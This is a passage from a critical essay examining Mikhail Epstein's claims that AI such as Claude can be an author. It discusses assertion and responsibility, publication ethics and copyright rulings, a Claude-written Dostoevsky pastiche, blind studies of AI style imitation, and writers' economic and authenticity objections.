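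Being unable to predict one's next words doesn't settle whether one is an author, since people often begin sentences without knowing how they will end. A model can also plan ahead to some extent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhymed couplet, often chose candidate rhymes before starting the second line and then built the line towards one of them. Epstein would do better to cite this finding than the Muse, because planning where a line will end is closer to meaning the line than taking dictation from a Muse is.

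### Who answers for the words

Many philosophers would still say that planning isn't enough. On William Alston's account, to assert something is to take responsibility for its being true, and so to be open to blame if it isn't. A model can write "I promise to help you paint your house" without taking on any obligation to help. By this standard, the line about Osaka only has the form of an assertion. If a reader asked Claude to justify it, Claude would give a fluent answer, but another copy might take the line back just as fluently, and neither would have a reputation to lose.

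This argument gives better support to the claim that a machine cannot answer for its words than to the claim that it cannot mean them. Small children mean what they say well before anyone holds them responsible for it. One could also follow Daniel Dennett and treat a system as having beliefs and intentions whenever that helps predict its behaviour. On that view, Claude might mean its words in a thin sense and still be unable to answer for them.

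A person can take responsibility for words that someone else wrote, as people do when they sign a printed greeting card. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff calls this appropriation. Epstein read the paper aloud and put his name first in the byline, which looks like appropriation, but his preface credits every word to Claude. If the Osaka line needs a correction, of the two, only Epstein can be expected to publish it.

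The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many scholarly journals follow, takes the same view. Since 2023 it has held that AI tools can't be authors, because they can't take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. Human authors must disclose how they used the tools and answer for everything in the text. Under this rule Epstein would be the sole author of *Dubito Ergo Sum* and would have to tell readers that Claude wrote most of it. Literary magazines don't have to follow this rule and can print other bylines.

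In the United States, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright of a picture with his program, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025). The court pointed out that the length of copyright depends on the author's lifetime and that heirs can inherit it, which makes little sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. People can still hold copyright in what they contribute to a work made with AI, but the Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control to count as the author.

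Epstein weakens his own claim to Claude's paper by insisting that he contributed nothing to it. In the United States, copyright protects his preface but probably not the paper. Under its terms, Anthropic transfers to users whatever rights it has in Claude's output, but it may have none in this paper.

Readers may eventually stop asking who wrote a text. Bajohr expects them to grow suspicious as generated text spreads, then tire of suspicion, and finally attend to what a text says regardless of its author. *Author—Anonymous and Distributed* (2024) offers some historical support, presenting the single named author as an anomaly among masses of unsigned and collective writing. In *Author, Linguistic Personality and Artificial Intelligence*, Klushina (2025) already counts AI as a new type of author for the study of style. However, her sample is an advertisement for a Moscow flat, which needs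 a source and a style but hardly needs its author to be a witness.

Suspicion may last longer than Bajohr expects, because a text's source may become easier to check. Svetlana Prokopyeva, in a column for Radio Svoboda, reports that OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT's text, and expects them to give prejudice against machine writing a firmer basis. How much readers care about the source also depends on the kind of text. A writer in the Athenaeum Review (2025) points out that hardly anyone minded who compiled the snippets in Google's search results, and contrasts this with the case of Jianwei Xun. Xun was the supposed philosopher behind *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian publisher Andrea Colamedici had produced with AI's help.

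Bajohr himself thinks literature may be the last kind of writing to be read this way. *Dubito Ergo Sum* would lose a great deal if it were. Without the names, it is a lively monologue by an unknown speaker, and a reader might reasonably take it for fiction in the style of Dostoevsky.

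## What is left for people, literature and scholarship?

Epstein had already asked Claude for fiction in the style of Dostoevsky, and he thinks the result changes what literary scholars can do. Scholars have long analyzed writers' styles. Epstein argues that they can now check their analyses by having a model write something new in the same style and seeing whether it captures the deep features of the original. This is the step from analysis to synthesis that he wanted from the transformative humanities, applied to a writer's whole style.

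The idea is older than computers. Marcel Proust wrote parodies of Balzac and Flaubert and considered them literary criticism in action. Few critics can write like Proust, but a model will produce a pastiche for anyone who asks.

### The missing night in *The Idiot*

In Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, Nastasya Filippovna runs off with the merchant Rogozhin on the day she is due to marry Prince Myshkin. The next day Myshkin finds that Rogozhin has stabbed her. Dostoevsky doesn't narrate the night in between, so Epstein asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write it. The model wrote many pages analyzing Dostoevsky's style and then ten versions of the scene, each about two pages long and developing a different psychological motif from the novel. Epstein chose the novel and the scene and judged the results. He doubts that any Russian author could reproduce the style so convincingly.

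In the fragment he quotes, Rogozhin tells Myshkin that she talked all night about Totsky, the guardian who had made her his mistress when she was a girl. She remembers French perfumes, silk dresses and Totsky's warm, soft hands. Then Rogozhin sees a knife on the table. She notices him looking, her face lights up, and she asks him to set her free.

This works as melodrama, and Dostoevsky wrote plenty of that, but it fits the novel badly. In the novel, Rogozhin shows Myshkin the body and then tells him a little about that night. He says she went to bed still talking about leaving for Oryol, and he took the knife from a drawer, where it lay inside a book. Claude's Rogozhin tells the same man a different story. The memory of Totsky is harder to judge. Dostoevsky has her say that Totsky would visit for two months a year, disgrace her and leave, and that she often thought of drowning herself. Her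 tenderness about his hands could be a bold reading of a damaged woman or a mistake, and a perfect imitation of Dostoevsky's style wouldn't settle which.

*Dostoevsky and Artificial Intelligence*, by Blaž Podlesnik (2025) of the University of Ljubljana, suggests another way to test the fragment. Drawing on the critic Efim Etkind, Podlesnik argues that Dostoevsky's characters lie and theorize fluently but get lost when they try to say what matters most to them. Claude's Rogozhin supposedly speaks "as if each word caused him pain", but his sentences are tidy and he reports her words in good order. Podlesnik thinks a model could imitate Dostoevsky's rough manner too, by varying a fairly small stock of familiar motifs and plot devices. For now, he says, experienced readers notice that the style's typical features seem oddly averaged.

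### Why a good imitation proves little

Even ten flawless versions would give the analysis only limited support. They count in its favour only if the model would have done worse with a wrong analysis or none. Claude had already learned from a huge amount of text, surely including Dostoevsky's novels and a good deal of criticism, so it could probably have imitated Dostoevsky anyway. The analysis also led to ten versions with different motifs. If these amount to rival explanations of the murder, we can't tell from the analysis which is right.

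The Russian poet Stanislav Lvovsky raises a related question: whether anything we learn by interpreting an imitation of Alexander Pope is about Pope, a "model of Alexander Pope", the language model, or the English of Pope's time as the training texts record it. Epstein assumes that we learn about Dostoevsky from Claude's scenes.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran the blind comparison that Epstein's experiment lacks. They had 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, with twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained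 it further) on one author's complete works at a time. The writers and a group of general readers with college degrees then judged pairs of passages, and no writer judged their own. Nobody told the judges that any of the passages came from a machine.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the same experiment with a smaller group of general readers. They count the pairs in which most of the judges chose the model's passage over the human one:

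| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is better written? | 17% | 62% |
| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 28% | 81% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 56% | 69% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 47% | 80% |

Epstein is an expert reader and he only prompted Claude, so his case is closest to the 28% in the table, where the trained writers usually found the human imitation closer to the author. His verdict could still be right, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was newer than the models in the experiment, and models have improved a great deal since. The fine-tuned model beat writers aged 25 to 35 who earned $75 a passage, but the researchers didn't compare it with the imitated authors' own passages, because judges might have recognized them.

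The success of fine-tuning counts against Epstein's method in another way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on pairs of a passage and an outline of what happens in it, with no description of the style. The prompted models did get a description, and the trained writers mostly rejected their work. The comparison is rough, because fine-tuning used several hundred times as much text. Still, the fine-tuned model produced the best imitations in the experiment without a critic's analysis, so a convincing imitation can't by itself show that an analysis is correct.

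A critic could make the method stricter by having a model write the same scene several times, with the proposed analysis, with a rival one and with none. Dostoevsky specialists would then rank the scenes without knowing which was which. If they consistently ranked the scenes based on the proposed analysis highest, that would be some evidence for it. A harder test would use a living novelist's forthcoming book. The model would write a chapter from an outline, and the critic could compare it with the real one when the book appeared.

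All these comparisons are limited by their short passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that more than 86,000 readers took a blind quiz in the *New York Times*, and 54% preferred the AI passages. But FlowingData (2026) points out that the quiz used short, isolated passages, which don't require sustained coherence. Two pages of Dostoevsky also require much less of it than the whole of *The Idiot*.

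### The body and the two hemispheres

Even if models learn to write whole novels, they still won't have bodies as people do. Claude took up this difference in its poem about wishing to cry and get soaked, then added that it might be making up for its lack of experience with "the intensity of imagination", much as a blind person develops sharper hearing. Epstein presents the poem as independent poetic thought. In the same essay, he treats having no body as an advantage, arguing that a mind without one has no lust for power and can recreate the structure of human feelings without having them.

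The comparison with blindness is misleading, because a blind person who listens more closely has another sense to rely on. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote that she understood how scarlet differs from crimson because she knew that an orange doesn't smell like a grapefruit. Claude can't smell an orange, and has only what people have written about rain and crying. That was enough for a good poem, but much of the imagination in it is borrowed. In the Russian the speaker is only barely breathing, but in the English verse translation the speaker trembles "with pain", which rhymes with "rain".

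A body, then, gives a writer something to report, which matters more in a memoir than in a fable about a bee. Epstein instead divides people from AI by how they think. He expects AI to act as the left hemisphere of a "syntellect", or "co-mind", and people to act as the right. By convention, the left hemisphere handles analysis, words and concepts, and the right handles images, emotion and space. He compares the two to a pianist's hands.

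Epstein's own examples don't all fit this division. The many pages analyzing Dostoevsky's style do belong on the left. But he also praises Claude for a lyric poem, for scenes of jealousy and humiliation, and for seeing a bank deadline as a kind of death, and he praises GPT for thinking of a dancing bee. These all rely on image and association, which he assigns to people. And Epstein himself set the tasks, coined the terms and decided what the results meant, which is mostly conceptual work.

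Epstein might answer that the hemispheres are only a metaphor and that either partner can do some of the other's work. But then poets and scholars can no longer use the metaphor to work out what will be left for them to do.

### The fate of intellectuals

The division is also hard to reconcile with *Intellect vs. Reason* (Epstein, 2025), an essay published five months earlier, which takes a distinction between two kinds of rationality from Kant and Hegel. Intellect analyses, categorises and follows rules. Reason, the higher kind, reunites what Intellect has separated and can accept contradiction. If AI is the analytic hemisphere, it should be Intellect, the lower kind. Yet the 2026 essay calls language models the pure embodiment of Logos and says that they consistently look for synthesis, which would make them Reason.

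Epstein doesn't make this connection himself, because the earlier essay is about politics and never mentions AI. In it, he tries to explain why educated people support violent or intolerant movements. He thinks the usual explanation, that they have given up on rationality, is true of fascists, who are open enemies of Reason. He calls radical left-wing intellectuals its "traitors" because they keep the habits of rational thought but use them to sort people into groups and judge the groups. His main example is the Russian intelligentsia, which prepared a revolution that then destroyed much of it. He thinks Western academics may be heading the same way, and he compares them to someone who steps on a rake and is hit in the forehead by the handle.

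Epstein's polemic is lively, but its evidence about the present is thin. He supports his picture of Western universities largely with a sentence Susan Sontag wrote in 1967 and general remarks about cancel culture. He also says that Intellect thinks in binary oppositions and labels people, but then sorts thinkers into people of Intellect and people of Reason.

The two essays together suggest a forecast for scholars that Epstein never quite makes. If machines take over the sorting and rule-following, the scholars he dislikes most would be the first to lose their work, and those who can synthesize would keep theirs. But he also thinks models are good at synthesis, so the second group's work may be at risk too. He does say that scholars can now work with AI on a scale that crosses cultures and epochs, and that nobody will live "at ease" beside a mind that knows more than any of us.

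### Artiphobia and better reasons to resist

Epstein attributes much of that unease to artiphobia, which he compares to class and racial hatred. He also calls it "hominism", or *liudizm* in Russian, from the word for "people", and he likes that the Russian term sounds like "Luddism". He thinks people who imagine AI enslaving them are projecting humanity's own predatory history onto it. He would rather they pictured it as Kant or Einstein than as Stalin.

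Epstein's allusion to the Luddites weakens his argument. These English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s mainly because employers were using the machines to cut wages and make shoddy cloth. They were not objecting to alien minds, and many of them were skilled at working with machinery.

Writers today have a similar complaint. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculate that fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words costs about $81, while the writers in their experiment would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 buys only raw text that someone still has to turn into a book, but the difference leaves plenty of money for editing. Even a novelist with no fear of AI can object to how Anthropic, which makes Epstein's favourite co-author, obtained books. The researchers cite a judge's finding that the company took at least five million from the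 pirate library LibGen.

Epstein wants AI to be a partner with some freedom of interpretation, and he accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of wanting a servant. A partner usually shares the proceeds and sometimes refuses a request, and one who knew *The Idiot* well might have warned Epstein about the drawer. But in the exchanges he prints, the model does what he asks.

Lost income and pirated books are strong grounds for complaint, but licences and fair payment could largely address them. Sameness is harder to fix, though one writer in the experiment thought creative writing programmes make people sound alike too. The strongest reason for resistance is that many people read to hear from another person, and this would remain even if models were varied and every author got paid. One of the 21 writers Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed said that readers buy a book expecting "another mind at work on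 the other side".

Podlesnik bases his case against imitation Dostoevsky on the same expectation. He argues that a text can change its readers only if they are confident that someone else is expressing a view of the world in it. He admits that the fully formed author readers imagine never existed, because Dostoevsky kept changing as he wrote. Readers can therefore be moved by a partly false picture of an author, and a machine's text could give them one as long as they didn't know a machine had written it.

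Readers rate creative writing slightly lower when they believe that a model wrote it or helped to write it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found this in 16 experiments with 27,491 people, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, and traced the effect to how authentic the writing seemed. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Some of that drop could be artiphobia. But a reader who values a war memoir less after learning that its author was never in the war isn't prejudiced, and the same may be true of a reader who wanted to read a person's work and learns that a program wrote it.

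Epstein shares this wish to meet another mind. He writes that AI restores to people a sense of another mind's presence, which the modern secular world had lost. He thinks Claude is such a mind, but Claude's conference paper gave readers little reason to agree.

Epstein's 2026 essay doesn't say how novelists will earn a living or what they will write. Lvovsky compares language models to the invention of writing, which freed poets from having to make everything easy to memorize. He expects much of what people now value in poetry to lose its worth and other things to gain it, but admits that he can't imagine what they will be. One writer whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed suggested that readers may want more fiction drawn from the author's own life and identity, because ChatGPT can't supply that. Epstein might welcome the interest in authors' lives, because he has wanted since 2012 for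 critics to study the person who writes. He would probably hate the interest in their identity, because *Intellect vs. Reason* is largely an attack on people who judge books by the group their author belongs to.
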